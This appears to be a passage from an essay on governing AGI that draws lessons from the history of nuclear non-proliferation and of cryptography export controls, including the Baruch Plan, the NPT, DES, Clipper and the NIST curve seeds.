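| Proposal | Who holds the weights | Who may use the system | Who benefits |
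|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The founding countries, in encrypted parts | Members, and other countries that follow the rules | Shareholders, with 10% for all countries that follow the rules |
| Open CERN for AI | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone who can use the models or research |
| Closed CERN for AI | The laboratory | Users the member states approve | Mainly the member states |
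| Windfall Clause | The company | Whoever the company allows | Whoever receives the donations |
| Guaranteed access for allies | The developer, or also the ally | Allied governments and approved organisations | Mainly those users |
| Guaranteed research access | The developer | Qualified researchers | The public, through published findings |

### Objections to a shared project

Negotiations could take too long. Intelsat was agreed quickly, but its first agreement still came two years after the American law that called for a global system, and the permanent one took almost four more. Even two years is over four times as long as an open model took to match Mythos Preview at hacking. Governments could prepare a treaty in advance, as Forethought suggests, but countries with leverage over the United States may hold out for better terms. In the 1960s the Europeans settled quickly partly because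 they had no technology of their own to bargain with. Today the United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them.

If a single project had the only AGI and someone stole the weights or seized control from inside, no other developer would have an equally strong system to respond with. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) includes both among the crises such a project should plan for. Dividing the weights among nine countries would make theft harder, but the project would still have to combine them somehow whenever it ran the model. If each founder could use the shutdown switches alone, a quarrel with any one of them could stop the whole system.

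Forethought only tentatively considers a joint project the best feasible option. It worries about bureaucracy and about concentrating so much power in one place, whereas well-regulated private companies could compete with each other.

The hardest part may be getting the leaders to join. Forethought thinks the United States would gain money, researchers and a secure supply of chips by joining. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. These threats would be more believable if everyone thought AGI was close, because the allies would then fear losing all influence. But the United States would also have more to gain by building AGI alone.

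In the 1960s the American government voluntarily shared satellites with other countries through Intelsat. It wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the space race and win friends in developing countries, and imposing a system on other countries would have undermined those goals. Militaries built separate satellites for their secrets, so Intelsat's members never had to share the most sensitive uses. With AGI, the same system might run a company's accounts and plan a war, so a government would find it much harder to share the first use without the second.

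## Nuclear technology, from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The control of nuclear technology is the fullest attempt so far to divide a technology into a restricted core and a public part. Since 1945 governments have tried to limit the bomb to a few states, or to none, while hospitals, laboratories and power companies around the world use the rest of the technology. But a nuclear reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb.

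A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium that contains an unusually high share of one form, uranium-235. Raising that share is called enrichment. Both materials are hard to make, so most attempts to control the bomb have focused on these materials.

### The American law of 1946

The United States built the first bombs with British and Canadian help. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the United States and Britain pooled their work and promised not to use the weapon without each other's consent, according to Brown, in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*. In September 1944 President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill agreed that "full collaboration" would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it, according to a record published by the State Department.

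The US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which became law that August, gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country and of nearly every plant that could make them. It also created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the materials for them, or using those materials to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish.

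Restricted data was secret from the start, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. On a plain reading of the law, restricted data included even a design a physicist had worked out at home. Anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The FBI had to investigate people's character, associations and loyalty before they could get access through a government contract or licence. Congress had in effect continued the Manhattan Project's wartime secrecy in peacetime, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

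The US Atomic Energy Commission could still supply hospitals and researchers with radioactive by-products, and with enriched uranium or plutonium as long as nobody received enough for a bomb. Private power stations were practically impossible, because the Commission could not license commercial reactors that produced bomb material, and most reactors do. *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls the result "a virtual government monopoly".

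The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries, even wartime allies, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A small group of British ministers decided on 8 January 1947 to build a British atomic bomb, according to *What's the Context?* (2022), an article by British government historians. The country could not afford it, and the ministers in charge of spending were not at the meeting. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

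Britain might have built an atomic bomb even without the American law. Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that he assumed the decision to build one had already been made, and nobody challenged him. But the law removed the main alternative, relying on a shared programme. NATO did not exist yet, and Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, concluded that a country wanting to be sure of atomic protection had to make its own bomb. Britain tested its first in 1952.

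The cut-off also came too late to protect the most important secrets. British scientists had gone home with what they had learned. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had been spying for the Soviet Union, which already had much of the information the law withheld from Britain.

### The line between safe and dangerous

In March 1946, five months before Congress passed the law, the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed a very different approach, in which an international authority would own and run every activity that could lead to a bomb and leave the rest to nations, companies and universities. A group of American consultants wrote the report, which was named after the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main author.

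*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classifies an activity as dangerous if it helps solve any of three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into enriched uranium or plutonium, and making these into a weapon. Uranium mining is therefore classified as dangerous, even though it is an early step in making a bomb. The report also classifies enrichment, making and extracting plutonium, and research on atomic explosives as dangerous.

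Radioactive tracers for medicine and research were the clearest example of a safe activity. Small research reactors were also safe if they used "denatured" fuel, which had been treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants were less sure about large power reactors that used denatured fuel, but accepted them with some supervision. A country that seized the fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it, giving other countries time to respond.

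The safe reactors would need fuel from dangerous plants, which would generate about as much power as the safe reactors did. Because the international authority would own the dangerous plants, it would own roughly half of all atomic power.

The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail if countries ran their own plants and competed with one another, because they judged that kind of rivalry impossible to police. An inspector at a national enrichment plant has to work out whether the owners intend to cheat, whereas if no country may own such a plant, finding one is enough to prove a violation.

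The consultants also expected the line between safe and dangerous to move, for example if someone found a way to use denatured material in a bomb. They wanted the authority to do its own advanced research so that it would recognise such changes, and they wrote that an agency unable to re-examine the line did not deserve confidence.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to a United Nations commission. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch wanted violators to face "immediate and certain" punishment that no Security Council member could veto. The United States would start to destroy its bombs only after the system was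 in place.

Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and then discuss how to check compliance.

Each side proposed a plan that required the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. The Americans were also quickly bringing their soldiers home from Europe, and they saw the bomb as protection against the Soviet troops who remained there.

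The commission adopted its report, including Baruch's plan, by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

The Soviet government was cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory. A gentler plan would probably have failed as well. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Stalin did approve a proposal for international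 inspection in November 1946, but this may have been mainly a debating move, since the Americans were by then attacking the Soviet position for not addressing inspection.

Truman was not much more flexible. The Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis told Summerscales that the president never really supported giving up the American stockpile and sharing secrets with the Soviet Union.

The plan also rested on the mistaken belief that uranium was scarce. In 1946 only a few mines seemed to have uranium good enough for weapons, so it seemed possible for an international authority to own them all. By the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than expected. Even if the Soviet Union had accepted the plan, the authority would have had to keep buying or closing new mines.

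The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Spies had shortened the work, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and plants.

### Atoms for Peace

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), delivered that December, President Eisenhower admitted to the United Nations that the American nuclear monopoly was over and predicted that the knowledge several nations already had would reach others, "possibly all others". If secrecy was going to fail anyway, the United States could at least get something in return for its knowledge, so it would help other countries with peaceful uses of nuclear technology if they promised not to build weapons.

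Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and bomb material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store it securely and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. He wanted to start with small amounts, partly so that countries would not first have to agree on worldwide inspections, the issue on which the 1946 talks had failed. Each contribution would also leave a little less material for weapons.

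Congress rewrote the atomic energy law the following year. One stated purpose of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* was to give cooperating nations the benefits of peaceful atomic energy as widely as technology and American security allowed. According to a history hosted by ICAAD, American companies could now own reactors and see more of the technical data, but they still could not own the fuel. The law kept nearly the same definition of restricted data and mainly changed who could receive it. The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* include a rule that allowed exchanges with other nations under one section of the law, though the general ban on exchanges remained. The government could therefore make agreements with particular countries without waiting for a worldwide system of safeguards.

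The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted, and it never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had proposed in his speech. It mostly inspects and advises, while governments and companies own the reactors, mines and enrichment plants. In 1946, the consultants had rejected a nearly identical arrangement, national ownership with international inspection, as unworkable.

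### The treaty of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. A country that first tested a device later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Article I forbids the five from giving nuclear weapons to anyone, or helping a country outside the group to make them. It does not forbid them from helping each other with designs, so the United States and Britain, which had resumed cooperation on weapons in 1958, could continue. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". The added phrase bars a member from building a bomb on the grounds that it is for peaceful work, such as digging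 canals.

Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. No member may sell them such material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, unless these safeguards apply. The five nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept safeguards.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

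In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for large excavations. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised this service to members without nuclear weapons, at a low price that excluded the cost of research, but nobody ever used it. The nuclear states would have kept the devices and sold only the explosions, much as an AI company sells a model's answers and keeps the weights.

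Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. The treaty was originally to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

| Activity | American law of 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal plan | Treaty of 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and research materials | Users supplied by the US Commission | Anyone | Any member |
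| Uranium mining | Private firms, with licences to transfer the ore | International authority | Any member |
| Enriching uranium, extracting plutonium | The US Commission and its contractors | International authority | Any member, with inspections for those without weapons |
| Power reactors | In practice, the US Commission | International authority for about half the power, others for the rest | Any member, with inspections for those without weapons |
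| Weapons | The US government | Nobody | Five states |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets individual countries enrich uranium and produce plutonium, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 thought hopeless. A member can legally build the plants that make bomb material, run them under inspection for years, and then leave the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

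### How peaceful programmes leaked

India showed the weakness of promises of peaceful use in May 1974, when it exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States material for it, both for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, a plausible phrase at the time because Article V of the treaty promised such explosions to other countries. India had never joined the treaty, so Article II did not bind it. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on limits to what they sell.

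Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan as countries that received help with peaceful nuclear technology and later built weapons, and adds that the treaty made their programmes legitimate. The claim about legitimacy is true only of France, which tested a weapon in 1960, before the treaty's cut-off date. India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and the cut-off date prevents them from joining as nuclear-weapon states.

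In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a company that enriched uranium for power stations. He took designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for weapons. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared control of Urenco, but multinational ownership did not stop a contractor's employee from copying the plans.

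Khan later ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. American and British officials exposed it in 2003 and 2004, after a shipment on its way to Libya was seized. Nuclear knowledge also spread from established nuclear powers. According to the Wilson Center, the CIA found evidence in the late 1970s, which it later confirmed, that China had given Pakistan information about weapon design. China did not join the treaty until 1992.

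A country can come close to a bomb without breaking any agreement, because making reactor fuel already takes much of the enrichment effort that a weapon requires.

Political scientists disagree about how much these leaks matter. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because the programmes attract attention and give a country more to lose from sanctions. The two findings may be compatible, since a research reactor and training can help a country's weapons programme even if the country never builds a power station. Most of the roughly thirty countries that generate nuclear power today have no nuclear weapons.

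### Counting the nuclear states

In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten such countries by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons.

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons in more than eighty years, and nine have them today. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly admit to having any. The tenth country, South Africa, built a few bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

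Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he gave his numbers as what might happen "unless we are successful", so they were not quite a forecast. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States signed a partial ban that August. Politicians who want a treaty also have reasons to choose alarming figures. Still, nine nuclear states is well below his lowest number for 1975.

The treaty has done much less to limit the arsenals of countries that already had the bomb. Countries produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons during the Cold War, according to Summerscales. In January 2026 there were an estimated 12,187, and Russia and the United States had about 83% of the usable weapons.

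### Why so few countries built the bomb

The simplest explanation is that bomb material is hard to make. Knowledge of how a bomb works did spread, as Eisenhower predicted, but enriched uranium and plutonium still require large plants, skilled people and many years. This probably explains why no private group has built a bomb, but it explains much less about rich countries. According to a Cold War intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault, a collection of declassified documents, eight countries besides France had the money and industry for nuclear weapons. The estimate put the cost of a very small programme at $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion, then $20 million to $30 million a year for one or two weapons. Many governments could have paid this, though a larger force with modern missiles cost far more.

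The analysts expected political and military motives to matter more than wealth or skill in whether a country built nuclear weapons. That looks right in hindsight, since Canada, West Germany, Japan, Italy and Sweden could all have built them and none did.

Alliances weakened the motive to build nuclear weapons, because a country that trusts an American promise of protection has less need for its own. Gowing's account of Britain before NATO fits this. But Britain continued its weapons programme after NATO was founded, and France tested its first bomb while a member. Both governments doubted that an ally would always risk destruction to defend them, and both wanted the status of a great power.

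Threats, as well as promises, kept American allies from building the bomb. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, and later pressed Taiwan to stop its own secret work. Both depended on American protection, which gave the United States a great deal of leverage. The historian Francis Gavin argues that stopping other countries, including allies, from getting the bomb was a central aim of American policy throughout the Cold War, and that the United States used treaties, guarantees, sanctions and sometimes threats of force to achieve it.

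Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions deterred several countries from seeking nuclear weapons, so sanctions never had to be imposed on them. In his account, once American laws of the 1970s had made the threat credible, governments that depended on the United States mostly avoided starting a programme, and those that went ahead had little to lose. Sanctions therefore look less effective than they were if one counts only the countries that suffered them, such as Pakistan and North Korea, which built bombs anyway.

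Some governments didn't want the bomb enough. The political scientist Scott Sagan distinguishes three motives for building it: a threat from abroad, the interests of politicians and officials at home, and ideas about what a respectable modern state does. In his view, domestic politics explains India's 1974 test better than any new danger, since Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was very unpopular at the time. Ideas about respectability also changed. France could treat its 1960 test as a sign of greatness, but after 1968 most countries that tested could expect to become outcasts.

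These explanations are hard to separate, because the same countries often had American protection, a lot of trade to lose and little wish for a bomb. The difficulty of making fissile material probably gave the other influences more time to take effect. A weapons programme took years and needed buildings and imports that foreign intelligence services could notice, so allies could offer protection or threaten to withdraw it before the first test. The delay did not stop governments that wanted the bomb badly enough to accept isolation, as Pakistan's and North Korea's did.

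In the 1960s the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* judged it unlikely that other countries would forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the two superpowers continued their arms race. The race went on for two more decades, and most countries still did not acquire them. That restraint may not last. In May 2026 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, according to SIPRI, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had expired in February. Germany and several other European countries, less sure of American protection than they used to be, have begun seeking nuclear guarantees from France and Britain, though so far they remain a long way from building their own weapons.

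## Cryptography, from secret invention to common use

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It takes only mathematics and a computer, unlike nuclear weapons, which spread slowly partly because bomb material is so hard to make. Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies did almost all the serious work on encryption. For the next 25 years, the American government tried to limit who could publish, sell or use strong encryption, and it abandoned most of that effort in 2000.

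### A discovery made twice

With older encryption methods, the sender and the receiver use the same key, so somebody has to deliver it beforehand. An army can send keys down its chain of command, but an online shop can't send a courier to every new customer. Public-key cryptography solves this. The receiver makes a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it.

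James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in a secret paper of January 1970 that such a system was possible in theory, but his scheme needed impractically large tables. His colleague Clifford Cocks suggested a workable method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The receiver multiplies two prime numbers and sends out the product. With the tiny primes 3 and 5, the product is 15. To send the number 2, the sender multiplies fifteen 2s together, which gives 32,768, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, 8. The receiver uses the two primes to work out that decoding the message requires multiplying three 8s together, which gives 512, and dividing by 15. The remainder is 2, the original message.

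Anyone can split 15 into the primes 3 and 5. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product.

Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, soon added a second method. He pointed out in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that his method had to broadcast three bits (0s or 1s) for every bit of the message, while Cocks's needed two. GCHQ did very little with either. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, thinks the agency understood the mathematics but not its importance, because soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers. GCHQ also did not come up with digital signatures, which let someone mark a document with a private key so that anyone can check the mark with the public one. The first military device to use public keys, a secure telephone, did not appear until the 1980s.

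GCHQ began publishing its papers in December 1997, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. It had stayed silent for so long partly to hide how closely it worked with the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security*.

By then the secret had no value, because outsiders had made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ's secret seems never to have leaked, but outsiders needed less than seven years to reach Ellis's idea and less than four to reach Cocks's method.

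The NSA looked for ways to stop this kind of publication. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that papers planned for a conference might break export law. He acted on his own initiative, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), but many researchers took the letter as a threat. The NSA's new director, Bobby Inman, had his lawyers draft a bill under which a board could restrict sensitive research for up to five years and violators could go to prison. The bill had no real chance in Congress, so Inman settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could submit papers to a committee where NSA members were a minority. Even Hellman, who distrusted the agency, voted for the scheme. The committee asked for very few changes.

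### The data encryption standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, asked companies for an encryption method to protect the government's unclassified data. After a second request in 1974, IBM submitted a cipher developed from its work for a bank that wanted to secure its cash machine messages. The NSA helped evaluate the cipher, which became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977.

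The NSA could perhaps have stopped IBM earlier. According to OTA, an office that advised Congress on technology, IBM's ciphers went to the NSA during the patenting process, and the agency chose not to classify them. But it wanted a short key. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. IBM had considered 64 bits and the NSA wanted 48, so they compromised on 56. The Senate committee wrote, more diplomatically, that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient".

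Hellman and other critics thought the key was short enough for the NSA to try every possibility. They also suspected a hidden weakness in the cipher's S-boxes, the tables that replace groups of bits with others, because IBM would not explain their design.

They were wrong about the S-boxes. Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM knew by 1974 about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the results differ. Comparing the two messages of a pair cancels out some of the key's effect, so the patterns can gradually reveal the key. IBM designed the S-boxes to make such patterns rare. After discussions with the NSA, it kept its reasons secret because they would have revealed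 the attack, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Biham and Shamir, describes the same attack, which they started investigating in 1988. The method first appeared in an academic publication in 1990, when IBM had known of it for about 16 years. The attack needed more than 100 trillion chosen messages to break DES, which made it useless in practice. So for about its first 13 years as the standard, DES protected its users against an attack the public didn't know about.

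The S-boxes turned out well, but accounts of who improved them conflict. The Senate committee found that the NSA only "indirectly assisted" with them and did not tamper with the design. But the NSA official Dickie George said in 2011 that "we had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011).

The critics were right to worry about the key's length. DES resisted clever attacks but not an attacker who could afford to try every key, which in 1977 meant a few governments at most. Most participants at a 1976 workshop thought a machine that could try every key would cost $10 million to $12 million and take between six months and ten years to finish. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The NSA would presumably have been among the first to build such a machine, though nobody has shown that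 it did.

DES also gave researchers outside the agencies a serious cipher to attack, and many of them learned cryptography by working on it. George said that the NSA no longer had a monopoly on cryptography after DES, and that the agency "greatly underestimated" how the internet would help outsiders work together.

### Weaker keys for export

American law treated encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a licence to sell them abroad. In 1992 the software industry reached a deal with the government that gave quick approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. Companies then made two versions of the same program. Netscape, for instance, sold a browser with 128-bit keys at home and an "export-grade" version with 40-bit keys abroad.

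A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so it has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possible values. The table shows how long an average search would take at the speed of a machine built in 1998, which needed about four and a half days for a 56-bit key.

| Key length | Who could normally get it in the mid-1990s | Average search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Almost anyone | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | Americans and Canadians, and some foreign banks | 4.5 days |
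| 128 bits | Americans and Canadians | 58 billion billion years |

The strong version cost hardly any more to make or run than the weak one. Companies weakened their products only because the law required it, and outsiders could sometimes reverse the change. By 1997 a free Australian program called Fortify could restore full-strength encryption to the export version of Netscape's browser.

IBM's subsidiary Lotus adopted a compromise for the foreign edition of its Notes software. The software used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits with each message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to guess only 40 bits, while everyone else had to guess all 64. Swedish officials and members of parliament who used Notes were unhappy when they found out in 1997.

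Researchers meanwhile showed how weak the shorter keys were. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message encrypted with Netscape's export version in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The same year volunteers using a large network of computers broke a DES message in about five months, according to NIST's retrospective *Data Encryption Standard*.

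In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built the DES-breaking machine used for the table. NIST puts the cost at about $130,000, while MIT CSAIL's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* gives $200,000. Even the higher figure is about a fiftieth of the lowest price most experts had suggested in 1976. In its first public contest the machine found the key in 56 hours, about half the time it needed on average. This showed that an organization without a superpower's resources could read messages encrypted with DES.

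### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the public strong encryption that the government could unlock. The NSA had designed a telephone chip called Clipper, which used an 80-bit key and a secret algorithm. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip would send a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the built-in key. Police with permission to listen could get both halves from the agencies, use them to recover the call's key and decrypt the call.

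In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the encryption while blocking the government's access. The receiving chip worked only if the block of data passed a test, but the test used a checksum of only 16 bits, so a random block passed about once in 65,536 tries. Blaze could find a false block that passed in 42 minutes on average. That was too long to wait before a telephone call, but someone sending a file could prepare the block in advance. Police who intercepted the message and decrypted the block would get nonsense.

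Clipper already had bigger problems than this flaw. It was voluntary, and customers who wanted privacy, especially those abroad, had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the American government could decrypt. Almost nobody outside the government bought one.

### PGP and Bernstein

People who wanted strong encryption without government access could already get it for free. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which gave anyone with a personal computer public-key encryption for files and email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated for about three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported munitions, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

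The export rules made it illegal to send PGP's code to Europe on a disk, but they did not cover printed books. MIT Press published the complete code as a book in 1995, and for a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages and rebuilt the program from them.

Daniel Bernstein challenged this distinction in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program, and officials had told him he needed a licence to publish it. A judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech protected by the US constitution, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two to one that the licensing rules were unlawful.

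The appeals court then decided to rehear the case with more judges, which cancelled the panel's ruling. The government relaxed its rules before the new hearing, so Bernstein never won a final judgment on the old rules. But by late 1999 officials had lost repeatedly and had good reason to expect to lose again.

### The end of the controls

The government loosened its export controls on encryption in steps. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the police to recover keys. In 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length after a one-time review, except to a few embargoed countries. It also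 let people publish encryption code online if they notified the government.

By then online shops needed strong encryption to protect credit card numbers, and American software companies complained that the rules made them lose sales to foreign competitors. Their complaint had some merit, because two Australian programmers had written a full-strength version of the web's security software in the mid-1990s and given it away, and anyone outside the United States could build it into a product.

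Export-grade encryption had also limited RSA keys to 512 bits, although they have to be much longer than ordinary keys to be as secure. Software still contained export-grade options in 2015, after the law behind them had ended, and researchers discovered two ways to exploit them that year.

The first attack, FREAK, required an attacker who could alter the traffic between a browser and a website. When a browser connects, it sends the website a list of the kinds of encryption it can use. The attacker changed this list to request the export-grade kind, which about a third of secure websites, including the NSA's, still offered. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted the weak key that came back, although they had never requested one. The attacker could find the two primes behind a 512-bit key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing.

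Logjam, which researchers announced two months later, exploited the export-grade version of Diffie and Hellman's method and did not need a browser bug. Many websites shared the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular secure websites were vulnerable.

These attacks worked on Americans as well as foreigners. The government had ended the restriction 15 years earlier, but it couldn't recall the weak software, just as it couldn't have recalled PGP.

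### What the agencies kept

The NSA still designs secret algorithms for the government and armed forces. According to the Crypto Museum, it has also made some of its encryption equipment available to selected businesses and foreign governments. The restriction on access to the algorithms seems to have held well, perhaps because few outsiders want them when good public ones are free.

Agencies also keep their codebreaking methods and hacking tools secret, though some of the tools have leaked. Outsiders don't know how far ahead the agencies are. The 16-year lead in differential cryptanalysis became known only because one of DES's designers wrote about it, and it dates from a time when far fewer outsiders were looking for attacks. Companies now do some of this research and publish it. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack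 that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature method, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES.

The NSA also continued to influence the encryption that everyone else used. Associated Press' *NSA has long role as top US locksmith, lock picker* (2013) reported revelations that the agency had weakened internet encryption to help it gather intelligence. The best-known case is Dual_EC, a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006. Whoever had chosen its constants could predict the numbers it produced, and therefore the keys made from them. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, distinguishes this real backdoor from another that many people suspected.

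The suspicion concerned elliptic curves, equations that public-key systems can use to get the same security from shorter keys. The NSA supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for a set of curves that NIST adopted in 2000, and never explained where the seeds came from. It might have tried huge numbers of seeds until one produced a curve that only it knew how to break. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best alternative explanation was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joking sentence about a pay rise for himself and a colleague, then forgotten the exact words.

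In October 2026 an Anthropic team using Claude found the real source of the NIST elliptic curve seeds, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The seed for the most popular curve, P-256, came from the time 1:52 am UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

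This makes a backdoor very unlikely. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had only about a billion curves to choose from. The most worrying technique that anyone had proposed relied on having about a trillion times as many to choose from. The program produces roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, which is still unexplained, but the allowance of 16 curves more than covers this difference.

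Most specialists already trusted the curves, which Valsorda notes help secure much of the web. But the NSA's silence left other people wondering about them for more than 25 years, and their suspicion was understandable after Dual_EC.

### Why the government gave way

One view is that publication and commerce made the controls impossible to keep. Foreigners had the mathematics, free programs and their own companies, so the rules mostly stopped Americans from selling what foreigners could get elsewhere. The other view is that the agencies gave up the controls because they had other ways to read messages. They could break into a computer before it encrypted a message, exploit software flaws, or get a company's help. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world.

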